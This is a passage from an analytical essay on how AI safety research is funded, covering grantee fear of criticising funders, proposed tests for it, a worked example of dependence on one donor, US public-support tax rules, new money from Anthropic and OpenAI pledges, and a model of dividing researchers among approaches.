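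Habryka made a similar point in reply. He agreed that Open Philanthropy was willing to work with its harsh critics, but guessed that Good Ventures was much less willing, and that public criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz could well affect whether a recommended grant went through. He gave no example of this happening, and Muehlhauser responded to several of his other points but not this one. The distinction between grantmaker and donor is still useful, because a grantmaker can honestly promise not to penalise critics but be unable to promise the same for the donor.

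The field's forums contain a lot of open criticism. In the comments on the announcement of the 2024 withdrawal, Habryka told Moskovitz that he thought the combined portfolio of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was quite bad for the world. One commenter said they had never seen anyone but Habryka express frustration with Moskovitz. Another replied that they had heard a lot of frustration with Open Philanthropy over the years, along with a lot of praise. The second commenter may have heard this in private, which would make the two comments consistent. A third commenter, who claimed to have talked to people close to Open Philanthropy's leadership, wrote from an anonymous account and wanted to remain anonymous.

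Fear of hostility, as well as money, can keep people quiet. Someone else in the thread said that many people avoid the forum because hostile replies and downvotes are unpleasant. This seems to have affected the donor, Moskovitz, too. He wrote that speaking up at all had probably been a mistake, and *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* notes that he has since deleted his account.

People may also exaggerate how much they fear for their funding. In the discussion of the post *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, one commenter argued that people who post anonymously because they fear looking foolish will tend to say they fear professional retaliation, since that is a more respectable reason. The commenter thought that effective altruism organisations retaliated about as much as other white-collar employers, but doubted that forum posts were usually the cause.

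This probably applies less to people who question particular grants. *Why People Use Burner Accounts*, published anonymously, asked why a fellowship that shared offices with Open Philanthropy had received $1.8m in December 2022, when Open Philanthropy had paused most new grants of that type. There may have been a good answer, since "most" allows for exceptions. But anyone who signed such a question would be challenging both the grantmaker and a recipient they might meet at a conference.

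The group behind *Doing EA Better* told one critic that a chilling effect leaves few examples because it stops people from publishing, and offered their own post as an example. The critic replied that it was self-fulfilling to publish under a pseudonym and then cite that as evidence that people have to, and named a teenager who had been well rewarded for challenging the movement's views on economic growth. A chilling effect would indeed leave few examples, but this also means that a shortage of examples can't count against the group's claim, so the claim needs some other kind of evidence.

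### What grantees of other foundations say

The Center for Effective Philanthropy, an American nonprofit that studies foundations, polled 121 nonprofit leaders for a 2013 report, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *48% of Charity Leaders Say Foundations Are Oblivious to Their Needs* (2013). Only 52% believed their foundations were aware of the challenges they faced. The center thought this might be partly because many leaders weren't comfortable being open with funders.

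The answers were much the same twelve years later. The center surveyed 408 nonprofit leaders and 227 foundation leaders in August and September 2025 (The Chronicle of Philanthropy). Among the foundation leaders, 93% thought their organisation was good at understanding grantees' challenges, but only 54% of the nonprofit leaders agreed (Almeida, 2026, *Foundations Think They Are Helping. 93 Percent of Nonprofits Disagree*). This gap could arise because grantees hide their problems, or because foundations don't listen when grantees describe them.

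The center also runs an anonymous survey, the Grantee Perception Report, which comes closer to measuring criticism. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Giving Charities a Voice* describes a 58-question version that the center sent to every nonprofit a foundation had supported in a given year. About 63% responded, rating the foundation from 1 to 7 on matters such as its effect on public policy. *More Truth Telling and Candor*, an essay on the center's website, says the survey has given foundations frank feedback, often for the first time, and that some changed their practices as a result. The Chronicle's *Can We Talk* recommends such confidential surveys because it would be "reckless" for most nonprofits to tell supporters about all their challenges.

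These findings suggest that caution around funders is common, and that AI safety grantees might hold back criticism even if their donors aren't unusually vindictive. The problem may well be bigger in AI safety, because its funding is concentrated. A typical organisation in the 2013 report got 20% of its revenue from foundation grants of all kinds, so losing one foundation would seldom have closed it. But admitting to a cash-flow problem is different from telling a funder that its theory of AI risk is wrong, and none of these figures measures how often people avoid that kind of criticism.

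### Tests that could settle it

An outside body could measure fear of the funder by asking all grantees the same questions and telling a randomly chosen half that the funder would see their names. The other half would answer anonymously. Suppose 35% of the anonymous group said the funder's strategy was badly wrong, but only 20% of the named group did. The difference of 15 percentage points would estimate the share of grantees who hold that criticism back when the funder can identify them. A lower response rate in the named group could also be a sign of fear.

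The field is barely large enough for this test, which would need about 135 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference. Coefficient made 232 AI grants in 2025, so at the 63% response rate it would get at most 146 answers in total. The five funders that reported their numbers made a total of 511 grants, which would give about 320 answers, or fewer if repeat grantees are counted only once. Several funders would therefore need to take part, or one would need to survey grantees from several years.

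Anonymity also offers weak protection in a field where a description of someone's research may identify them. A list experiment avoids this problem. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "I have held back criticism of a funder because I feared losing money." Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% of respondents have held back criticism. The method protects individuals well but gives imprecise results. With 150 people in each group and typical variation in their answers, the margin of error would be roughly 23 percentage points.

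To test whether funders punish criticism, a researcher could match people who have publicly criticised a funder with people who haven't but have similar work, experience and past funding, then compare how often each group's later applications succeed. The criticism has to come before the decision, since rejection also turns people into critics. The researcher should count criticism of the donor separately from criticism of the grantmaker, a distinction Habryka makes. Manifund's Trace database could supply the grants, but funders would have to provide the rejections. Even a careful comparison could miss some punishment, because the people who dare to criticise may be those whose work is good enough to get funded anyway.

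Testing for selection, where a funder chooses people who already agree with it, requires a comparison over time. Researchers could ask applicants for their opinions of a funder before it decides, then ask again a year later and check what they have published. Where a fund scores its applicants, the best comparison would be between those who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one. If the winners' private opinions stay the same while their public criticism drops, they are probably holding back. If their private opinions also become warmer, the grant may have persuaded them or made them grateful. If successful applicants agreed with the funder more than unsuccessful ones did before the decision, that would suggest selection, though the funder might have chosen them because their proposals were better.

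Nobody appears to have published any of these tests for AI safety grantees. Funders could start with the anonymous survey, which doesn't require their confidential records, but a study of what happens to critics might do more to change behaviour. The group that wrote *Doing EA Better* under the name ConcernedEAs said it would probably stay anonymous until funders sent "costly signals" that deep criticism was safe, meaning actions rather than more assurances. Giving an outside researcher the records of rejected applications would be such a signal, because a funder that had been punishing its critics would have good reason to refuse.

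## Working out how exposed an organisation is to one donor

A director or trustee can do little about how concentrated the field's funding is, but can work out what would happen to their own organisation if its largest donor left. The first step is to calculate the dependence share, which is the share of the organisation's income that comes from that donor. Signed grants and savings also matter. An institute that gets 80% of its income from one foundation may be fairly safe if it holds three years of signed grants, but in serious trouble if it has only six months of savings.

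The right-hand column of this checklist describes an invented institute in the second position, which spends $2m a year.

| Quantity | How to work it out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence share | Largest donor's money divided by total income, averaged over several years | 80% |
| Months of reserves | Savings free for any use, divided by monthly spending | 6 |
| Committed grants | Months until the largest donor's signed grants run out | 0 |
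| Notice of non-renewal | Months between hearing "no" and the last payment | 0 |
| Replacement | Funders who could cover the largest donor's share, and how long they take to decide | Very few, perhaps six months |

Calculating the dependence share by grantmaker as well as by donor is useful because two donors who follow the same grantmaker's advice may stop funding the organisation at the same time.

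Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, says the true test of over-concentration is whether another funder could replace the main one. He thinks that often no other funder could take over as majority funder. A trustee can check this by comparing the money the organisation would lose with the grants that other funders usually make. The example institute would need to replace $1.6m a year. Coefficient's average AI grant in 2025 was about $1.8m, but SFF's average recipient got about $385,000, so the institute would need about four grants of that size. The trustee should also ask whether a replacement donor's wealth would fall at the same time as the first donor's, since several donors may be heavily invested in AI.

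### Eight months without the largest grant

Suppose the institute has ten staff who cost $150,000 a year each, and spends another $500,000 a year on rent, computing and travel. Its total spending is about $167,000 a month. Its other donors give about $33,000 a month, so without the foundation it would lose about $133,000 a month, and its $1m of reserves would last seven and a half months.

In practice it has less time. If the board wants to give everyone two months' paid notice before closing, it must keep back $250,000, and it has to decide after five and a half months. Cutting costs early buys more time:

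| End of month | What the director does | Reserves with cuts | Reserves without cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learns that the foundation won't renew | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | Freezes hiring and cuts the $500,000 of non-staff costs by 40%, mostly from computing and travel | $867,000 | $867,000 |
| 2 | Sends off applications and gives three researchers notice | $750,000 | $733,000 |
| 3 | Answers funders' questions and hands over the three researchers' work | $633,000 | $600,000 |
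| 4 | Says goodbye to the three researchers and ends their projects | $517,000 | $467,000 |
| 5 | Without cuts, would have to start closing now | $438,000 | $333,000 |
| 6 | Asks existing donors for emergency money | $358,000 | $200,000 |
| 7 | Plans for closure in case the answer is no | $279,000 | $67,000 |
| 8 | Hears back, or gives the other seven people notice | $200,000 | – |

With the cuts, the institute could wait six months for a new funder's answer and still have just enough to close properly, since two months' pay for seven people is $175,000. If the funder then took another month to send the money, the institute would no longer have enough.

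Some funders are much faster. When Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants, it aimed to answer the less urgent ones within six weeks, though it warned that some would take longer. But Oliver Habryka once waited six months for its answer, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter post, reports that the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety group, also complained of six-month grant cycles. Even an answer within six weeks would come after the example institute had told the three researchers to leave. The director could delay giving notice in the hope of a quick approval, but if the application were rejected after a long wait, there would be less money left for everyone.

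### The US public support test

In the United States, a charity that depends on one donor can also lose its status as a public charity. Under the usual test in the Internal Revenue Service's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), at least a third of a charity's support over five years must come from the general public, government or other public charities. A private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support over those years, and a husband and wife count as one donor.

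The example institute receives $10m over five years, so the cap is $200,000 per donor. The foundation gives $8m, of which only $200,000 counts. The result depends on who gives the other $2m.

| Sources of the $10m | Public support | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8m from the foundation, $2m from small donors | $2.2m | 22% | Fails the one-third test, may use the fallback |
| $8m from the foundation, $400,000 each from five donors | $1.2m | 12% | Fails the one-third test, may use the fallback |
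| $8m from the foundation, $1m each from two donors | $0.6m | 6% | Fails both tests |
| $8m from another public charity, $1m each from two donors | $8.4m | 84% | Passes |

A charity that gets 80% of its support from one private foundation can reach at most the 22% in the first row. To pass the one-third test, a charity can get at most about 69% of its support from one such donor, and only if all the other money counts in full. A charity funded only by large donors would need at least 17 of them to pass.

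The fallback is a 10% test, under which a charity with 15% public support, for example, can still qualify by explaining in its return why it is publicly supported in nature (IRS, *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*). The regulation requires such a charity to keep trying to attract new public or government money (IRS, 2014). A board that represents more than the donors' interests also counts in the charity's favour, as does research that universities or the public widely use. A research institute with 12% public support would need a stronger case on these grounds than one with 22%, which might well qualify.

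The last row of the table passes because the 2% cap doesn't apply to grants from other publicly supported charities, although the IRS still caps money that a donor gave the other charity specifically to pass on. Donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants, are treated more generously. Hopkins' Nonprofit Counsel's *Case Made for Jettisoning Proposal to Change Public Support Regulation* explains that the law regards the charity holding the account as the giver, so the whole grant counts as public support. In 2017 the government proposed tracing these grants back to the original donor and applying the cap, according to the National Law Review. The project was missing from the government's 2025–26 plan, according to EY's *IRS and Treasury 2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan includes various projects* (2025), and it is unclear whether work on it will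 continue.

An institute could therefore pass the test easily while getting nearly all its money from one person's donor-advised fund, although it would be just as exposed if that person lost interest. Passing is a poor sign of independence, and trustees need to know whose money they receive as well as which legal entity pays it.

The IRS doesn't require a charity to do the calculation in its first five years, but advises doing it privately, because the sixth year's result will depend partly on money received in those years. An older charity becomes a private foundation if it fails both tests two years running, and then owes tax on its investment income. Charities can exclude an "unusual grant", meaning a large and unexpected gift from a disinterested donor, but yearly grants from a foundation that pays most of the budget would be hard to describe as unexpected. The accounting firm EY (2025)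 recommends asking the IRS to confirm that a gift qualifies.

### The loss of FTX's grants, and two uneven incomes

A donor who runs out of money may be unable to pay even the grants it has signed. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the staff of its Future Fund wrote in their resignation letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund had made large awards to other grantmakers and support organisations, including $15m to Longview and $13.9m to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Even grantees who had received their money couldn't be sure of keeping it, because FTX's creditors might want it back.

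When FTX collapsed, the obvious replacement funder was Open Philanthropy. It honoured its existing commitments but paused most new ones in AI, biosecurity and community-building for what it hoped would be about a month. It also raised its standards, because FTX's former grantees would now be competing for its money and its own available capital had fallen over the past year. Open Philanthropy was large enough to be a backup for FTX, but a trustee who had listed it as one would have been wrong to assume it would be as willing to fund new groups as before.

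Open Philanthropy rescued some of the work. For example, it gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalise. It also spent $753,162 on helping individual grantees move to other careers, which was useful to them but didn't continue their projects.

Tax filings can make an organisation look more fragile than it is. Redwood Research's income was $13.9m in 2021, $12.0m in 2022, $10.0m in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* treats the 2024 figure as evidence that independent research is fragile, though it acknowledges that a grant cycle may have ended. Over the four years, Redwood's income exceeded its spending by about $5m, and its net assets at the end of 2024 would have covered more than two years of spending at that year's rate.

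Accounting may explain part of the swing. Under one common method, a charity records a multi-year grant as income in the year the funder promises it, so its income looks low in the following years. The filings don't list Redwood's donors or the length of their grants. Redwood's spending also fell from $12.6m in 2023 to $2.9m in 2024, and the filings don't show how much of that fall was planned. Its reserves lasted until it got more than $70m from Coefficient in 2026, but that grant probably leaves it highly dependent on one funder.

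At the end of 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had just over two years of reserves and didn't hold a fundraiser (MIRI, 2024). A year later it tried to raise $6m and got $3.4m, almost half of it from an SFF match. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that an anonymous donor then gave $2.9m and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10m, which together with the fundraiser roughly tripled its reserves. About 350 people had contributed to the fundraiser, but Moskovitz alone supplied 61% of the combined $16.3m. The donations made MIRI much safer in the short run but raised its dependence share for the period.

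### Notice, exit grants, caps and matching

Advance notice is probably the easiest thing to ask a funder for. If the foundation in the worked example had warned the institute six months before its last payment, the director could have sent applications two months after the warning and received an answer two months after the money stopped. The institute would have used about $267,000 of its reserves, and nobody would have had to leave.

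An exit grant gives a departing funder's grantees time to adjust. Three months of the foundation's usual support would be $400,000, enough for the institute to keep all ten staff until the end of month eight and still afford their notice pay. Some commenters suggested exit grants of this length for former FTX grantees whose work Open Philanthropy didn't want to support permanently. Lightcone got an exit grant in 2023. Exit grants only delay the loss of funding, so they help most where another funder is likely to take over.

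Multi-year grants let an organisation hire people who wouldn't move for a one-year job. They also give it a year's notice if the funder decides on renewal a year before the grant ends. But they don't protect against a donor going bankrupt. Several grants with different end dates are safer than one three-year grant, which only postpones the risk of losing all the funding at once.

A cap on one funder's share limits dependence more directly. Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. It says this can work like a match, since each dollar from another donor lets Good Ventures give about one more dollar. If the cap is a share *c* of the budget, each outside dollar makes room for *c*/(1 − *c*) dollars from the main funder, which is $1 at a cap of 50% and 50 cents at a cap of one third.

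A cap on one donor's share can also hurt the grantee. The example institute has $400,000 from other donors, so a 50% cap would limit the foundation to another $400,000 and shrink the budget from $2m to $800,000. If one of the other donors later left, the foundation would have to cut its grant by the same amount. A board that wants a cap should therefore phase it in as it finds new donors. Funders should be careful about imposing a cap on work that few others like, because the grantee would lose money over a shortage of donors that it can't control.

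Coefficient has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors. MIRI's fundraiser, which SFF matched up to $1.6m, gives some idea of what a match can do. Donors gave $1.29m of their $1.80m in the last week of December, when MIRI says many rallied to secure the full match. New donors contributed 38% of the money, but nobody knows how much they would have given without the match, and year-end appeals often do well anyway.

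An organisation that finds more donors may still be dependent in another way. METR, which tests AI models before their release, deliberately reduced its reliance on the field's main funder and found support from foundations outside the usual network, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It still relies on AI companies to voluntarily give it access to their unreleased models. The trustees of a group like METR should add a row to the checklist for any company that could stop the work by refusing access, even if the group had enough money.

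## Judging whether money from AI companies makes funding more plural

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The company, its founders and its staff have promised a large part of those shares to good causes, and the OpenAI Foundation already holds about a quarter of OpenAI. If a modest fraction of this wealth goes to AI safety, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna will no longer provide most of the field's money.

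Funding could stay narrow even with new donors. They might give through the same grantmakers or share those grantmakers' opinions. They might also avoid research that could hurt the companies that made them rich.

### What the donors have promised

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out the terms of Anthropic's pledges. In this table, the values for Anthropic use its listing price of $83 a share, and the value for the OpenAI Foundation uses OpenAI's May 2026 valuation of $850bn.

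| Source | Size | Value | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of their equity | $112bn | Some shares around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Anthropic's employees, with the company's match | Pledged shares, matched 3-for-1 or 1-for-1 | about $66bn | Mostly by mid-May 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares | $70bn | No timetable |
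| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | $220bn | Has pledged $1bn for 2026 |

The founders' pledges are the least binding. Anthropic's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided on recipients, amounts or dates.

Employees have gone further, since about half take part in a formal programme. Anthropic adds three shares for every share that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for every share from newer staff. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged $23bn, which would draw $53bn in matches at $95 a share. That is an average match of 2.3 to 1, so about two thirds of the pledged stock probably qualifies for the higher rate. The Associated Press reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The restriction lasts 180 days but could end earlier, after the company reports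 its first-quarter results.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund may do little for outside safety research. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company does its safety and interpretability research in-house because that work also has commercial value. It gives AI's effect on workers as an example of what the fund could address. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, which has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund each time the company's value rises by half. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had settled who would choose the beneficiaries of their plans or how much the public would learn about them.

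The OpenAI Foundation has the largest holding but has so far promised only a small part of it. The $1bn it pledged in March 2026 is less than half a per cent of its stake. The headline of Beaty (2026), *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, presents the money as a response to job losses. If Manifund's estimate of $250m for the AI resilience programme is right, the programme would get about a quarter of the $1bn, and only part of that quarter would go to model safety.

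### The estimate of $37bn a year

The best-known forecast comes from Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three pools of money:

1. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of $850bn is about $220bn.
2. Anthropic's founders own perhaps 13% of a company then worth $900bn, and 80% of that is about $90bn.
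3. Anthropic's employees and the company's match contribute about $60bn.

She assumed the donors would want to spend 10% of this $370bn each year, or $37bn. If both companies doubled in value and donors spent 15%, they would spend over $100bn a year.

The listing changed the parts of this sum more than the total. A pledge of $112bn implies that the founders own about 9% of Anthropic, less than Ransohoff assumed, but the company is worth more. Her three pools now come to about $398bn, or $40bn a year at 10%. Adding the Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced five months after her post, would raise the annual figure to $47bn.

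The 10% figure is harder to defend. Ransohoff chose it because foundations pay out 5–9% a year on average and donor-advised funds 20–25%. Alexander Berger called 10% "not a crazy assumption" in *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a debate in Asterisk, a magazine that Coefficient funds. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, replied that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. He also warned that donors can leave money in donor-advised funds indefinitely, since the law doesn't require these accounts to pay anything out. Berger thought the average payout was around 20%, but Reich pointed out that some accounts can still pay out nothing for decades.

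The disagreement matters a great deal for AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts all philanthropic funding for the field up to mid-2026 at under $5bn, and suggests that it could get that much every year if Ransohoff is right. That would be about 14% of her $37bn. At Reich's rates the same 14% would be only $500m to $750m a year, less than the roughly $1bn that Coefficient expects to give in 2026. (Reich's figures seem to describe giving as a share of personal wealth, so they suit Anthropic's founders better than a foundation whose assets already belong to a charity.)

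### Who would make the decisions

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so roughly 2,650 of them take part in the donation programme. Each could in principle become a separate funder. With the match, the pledged shares average about $25m per participant at the listing price, although early employees presumably hold far more than recent ones.

Most of these people have full-time jobs and no experience of grantmaking. Reich argued that rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. He recommended giving through a body such as Coefficient Giving because it avoids this trade-off. Coefficient says it already advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of whom could give billions.

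Berger expected new donors to defer to existing organisations such as his own, Coefficient, for "well under 50 percent" of the money. He said that about half belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which would make its own decisions, and that some of the other donors wouldn't listen to Coefficient at all. He has an interest in playing down Coefficient's dominance, but he is surely right about the OpenAI Foundation.

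The effect on concentration depends on how these donors choose grants. Suppose another $5bn a year were added to the 2026 projections. The "independent donors" in this table are 50 people who give equal amounts and choose their own grants.

| Who directs the extra $5bn | Largest funder's share | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|
| No extra money | 54% | 3.0 |
| All Coefficient | 88% | 1.3 |
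| Half OpenAI Foundation, half Coefficient | 51% | 2.4 |
| Half OpenAI Foundation, a quarter Coefficient, a quarter independent donors | 40% | 3.7 |
| Half OpenAI Foundation, half independent donors | 40% | 5.4 |

Even if nobody at Anthropic gave through Coefficient, there would be only 5.4 effective funders, because the OpenAI Foundation would direct 40% of the money. Having thousands of independent donors instead of 50 would hardly change this. The fourth case is probably the most likely. It would make funding only slightly more plural than it would be with no new money, though the field would be almost four times as large.

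A shortage of grantmakers could also push donors towards the existing ones. Hazell (2026) guesses in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. If 60 people directed the whole $6.9bn, each would be responsible for about $114m a year. New donors who want advice will mostly ask the same few dozen people, unless somebody trains more grantmakers or sets up new large grantmaking organisations.

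### Whether the new donors would think differently

AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism. Many current AI safety grantmakers do too. Anthropic's employees have also chosen to work for a company that builds the most advanced AI it can. Some critics of the industry therefore expect the employees' donations to favour technical research done in cooperation with AI companies, and to neglect campaigns to stop those companies.

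Adding donors can't make up for a shared outlook. If the correlation between funders' errors is 0.5, 2,650 funders are only as reliable as two independent ones. If the correlation were 0.1, ten funders would be as reliable as 5.3 independent ones. A few donors who really disagreed would therefore add more than all of Anthropic's staff if the staff thought much like Coefficient.

There is no good measure of how similar these donors' views are. Some of their money will go to causes such as global health and animal welfare, which tells us little about their views on AI. Anthropic gave $40m in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, so people connected with the company aren't all averse to political work. But a company can support safeguards it finds acceptable and still oppose a halt to its main business.

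The way employees give may further narrow what they fund. Shares in a donor-advised fund normally go to charities, while a lobbying group like CAIP needed money that wasn't tax-deductible. An employee who wanted to support such a group would probably have to give up both the tax benefit and the match. Under the 3-for-1 match, $1m of shares would provide $4m for a research institute but only $1m for a lobbying group. Even an employee who thought advocacy was twice as valuable per dollar would do better by giving to research.

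The OpenAI Foundation adds a more distinct view, since it treats jobs and the wellbeing of teenagers as part of its response to AI. This could help researchers whose subjects Coefficient doesn't regard as safety, but it would do less for someone with an unusual theory of alignment.

### Whether donors can be independent of the companies

Safety researchers sometimes need to say that a company's model is dangerous, or that a law should stop the company from training the next one. Their largest donors already have money in one such company, Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124m funding round in May 2021 and is a board observer. Moskovitz and Tuna were also early investors, and Moskovitz has been a board observer too. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient, joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president,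 Daniela Amodei, one of the seven founders who have pledged their shares.

Critics say this amounts to capture. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes a cycle in which the field sends talented people to AI companies, the companies make them rich, and their money then funds the groups that evaluate those companies. Groups whose findings would restrain the industry would then find it harder to raise money, even though no donor set out to punish them. The post compares this with drug research, where a company that pays for an evaluation of its own drug must disclose that it paid.

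Some of the post's numbers are badly wrong. For example, it gives Coefficient's total grants for all causes since 2011 as $336m, but the Associated Press reports more than $8bn since 2014. The facts about the investments and the marriage don't depend on those numbers. The post also says it found no evidence that Karnofsky's job has influenced Coefficient's grants.

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, now worth billions, to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from selling it, according to a New York Times report reproduced by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Moskovitz told the newspaper that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

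The transfer counters the accusation that the couple want to get richer, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Suppose a research group argues for a law that would slow AI development and reduce Anthropic's value by 10%. Anthropic's founders would then have $11bn less to give away. A founder who doesn't want personal wealth might still refuse to fund the group, because the $11bn could have paid for a lot of other safety research, or malaria nets. The nonprofit that holds the couple's stake faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Moskovitz's call for a slowdown is decent evidence of his sincerity, because a slowdown would probably reduce the value of that stake.

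Another reply to the critics is that grantees do criticise the companies. Open Philanthropy's staff once compiled a list of examples, and SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, is a more detailed case. Tallinn is its main funder, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on its rating methods. SaferAI has still lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7.

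Anthropic still ranks first among the twelve companies, and it may deserve to. The downgrades show that SaferAI is willing to publish bad news about its main funder's investment. But even a lenient assessor would lower a company's score if its practices got worse, so SaferAI might still have been harsher without Tallinn's money. Someone could check by giving the same evidence to assessors who receive no AI money and comparing their scores with SaferAI's. In the meantime, SaferAI could publish a conflict-of-interest policy, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says it lacks.

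Evaluators can also restrict whose money they take. METR's donors, for example, now include the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large American foundation from outside the field. These restrictions will become harder to apply as AI company employees give through donor-advised funds, which can hide the original donor. An evaluator that wanted to limit money from Anthropic's staff would have to ask who was behind each gift, and some donors prefer to stay anonymous.

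Companies also support outside researchers directly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's own product, to people who study the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The company releases such models itself and suggests topics, though it also invites other ideas. These grants could help a graduate student who needs to run experiments, but credits don't cover living expenses, so researchers still need another funder.

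### If AI shares fall by 80%

Anthropic's share price moved by more than $30 in its first three days of trading. Between the Thursday and the following Monday, the value of the company's charitable commitments, excluding the founders' pledges, fell from $156bn to $144bn. That $12bn drop was more than six times what all philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

Chen asked people who know the field how likely it was that Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading companies would lose about 80% of their value within two years. One said that Claude had estimated 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. The estimate is rough, but a 10% chance of losing most of its income is a serious risk for a field.

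This table shows which funders would cut their grants at the same time if half of the extra $5bn came from the OpenAI Foundation and half from independent donors at Anthropic. It assumes that each funder cuts its grants in proportion to its losses. The exposures are invented, because most donors don't publish what they own.

| Funder | Share of wealth in AI | Grants before ($m) | Grants after ($m) |
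|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 100% | 2,750 | 550 |
| Anthropic donors | 100% | 2,500 | 500 |
| Coefficient Giving | 50% | 1,000 | 600 |
| All others | 25% | 602 | 482 |
| **Total** | | **6,852** | **2,132** |

A single shock would cut the field's funding by 69%, but the effective number of funders would rise from 5.4 to 6.4 because the largest funder would shrink the most. Someone looking only at the HHI would think the field had become healthier. A group that had carefully found three donors, at the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic and Coefficient, could see all three cut their grants in the same month.

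The real losses might be smaller, since donors who had already sold their shares would keep the proceeds, and a foundation could spend a larger share of its remaining assets. They could also be larger, because Anthropic's founders can revoke their pledges and may want to keep what they have left after losing 80% of their wealth.

One of the people Chen consulted suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. That depends on why the shares fell. A month before Anthropic listed, *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?* (Marcus, 2026) gave several reasons to doubt the companies' valuations, including price wars with Chinese open-weight models and the legal liability that badly controlled agents could create. A price war would make powerful AI cheaper and more widespread while destroying the companies' profits.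 Chen also suggested that the government might shut Anthropic down in favour of a rival's model. In either case, the need for safety research could grow just as its funding collapsed.

TNW describes outside scrutiny of the leading companies as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Donors could weaken that link by selling AI shares when they are allowed to and investing the proceeds elsewhere. Employees could start in the spring, but the founders may have to hold most of their shares until November 2027, which would cover half of the two years Chen asked about. Selling would protect the field less if a slowdown in AI also brought down the rest of the economy, as some Anthropic employees have told one of Chen's commenters it would.

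## Models of how funding divides researchers among approaches

More donors could keep more research agendas going, including some that experts may think inferior. One reason to fund those agendas is that if every scientist sensibly picks the most promising approach, nobody finds out whether the second most promising one works. Much of the theory on this in philosophy of science goes back to Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), which uses continental drift as an example. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force was strong enough to move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the idea. Du Toit may have been unreasonable, given the evidence he had, but geology benefited from his persistence.

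### Ten researchers and two approaches

Suppose ten researchers can each work on approach A or approach B. A has a 70% chance of being workable, and B has a 30% chance. If an approach is workable, each researcher on it has a 50% chance of making it succeed. With *n* researchers, A succeeds with probability 0.7(1 − 0.5ⁿ) and B with probability 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ).

| People on A | People on B | Chance that at least one approach succeeds |
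|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.30 |

The tenth person on A raises A's chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the first person on B gives B a 15% chance. So even a funder who is certain that A is better should put four people on B.

If a sole funder wrongly thinks B is better and puts everyone on it, the chance of success is 0.30. If it instead puts six people on B and four on A, the chance is 0.76. The mistake lowers the chance of success by 40 percentage points in the first case but only two in the second, so a funder that splits researchers between the approaches has little need to know which is better.

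This argument supports hedging, which doesn't necessarily require many funders. Kitcher imagined a "philosopher-monarch" who directs all of science and could order the best split of researchers. Ten small funders who all backed approach A would do worse than one large funder who hedged.

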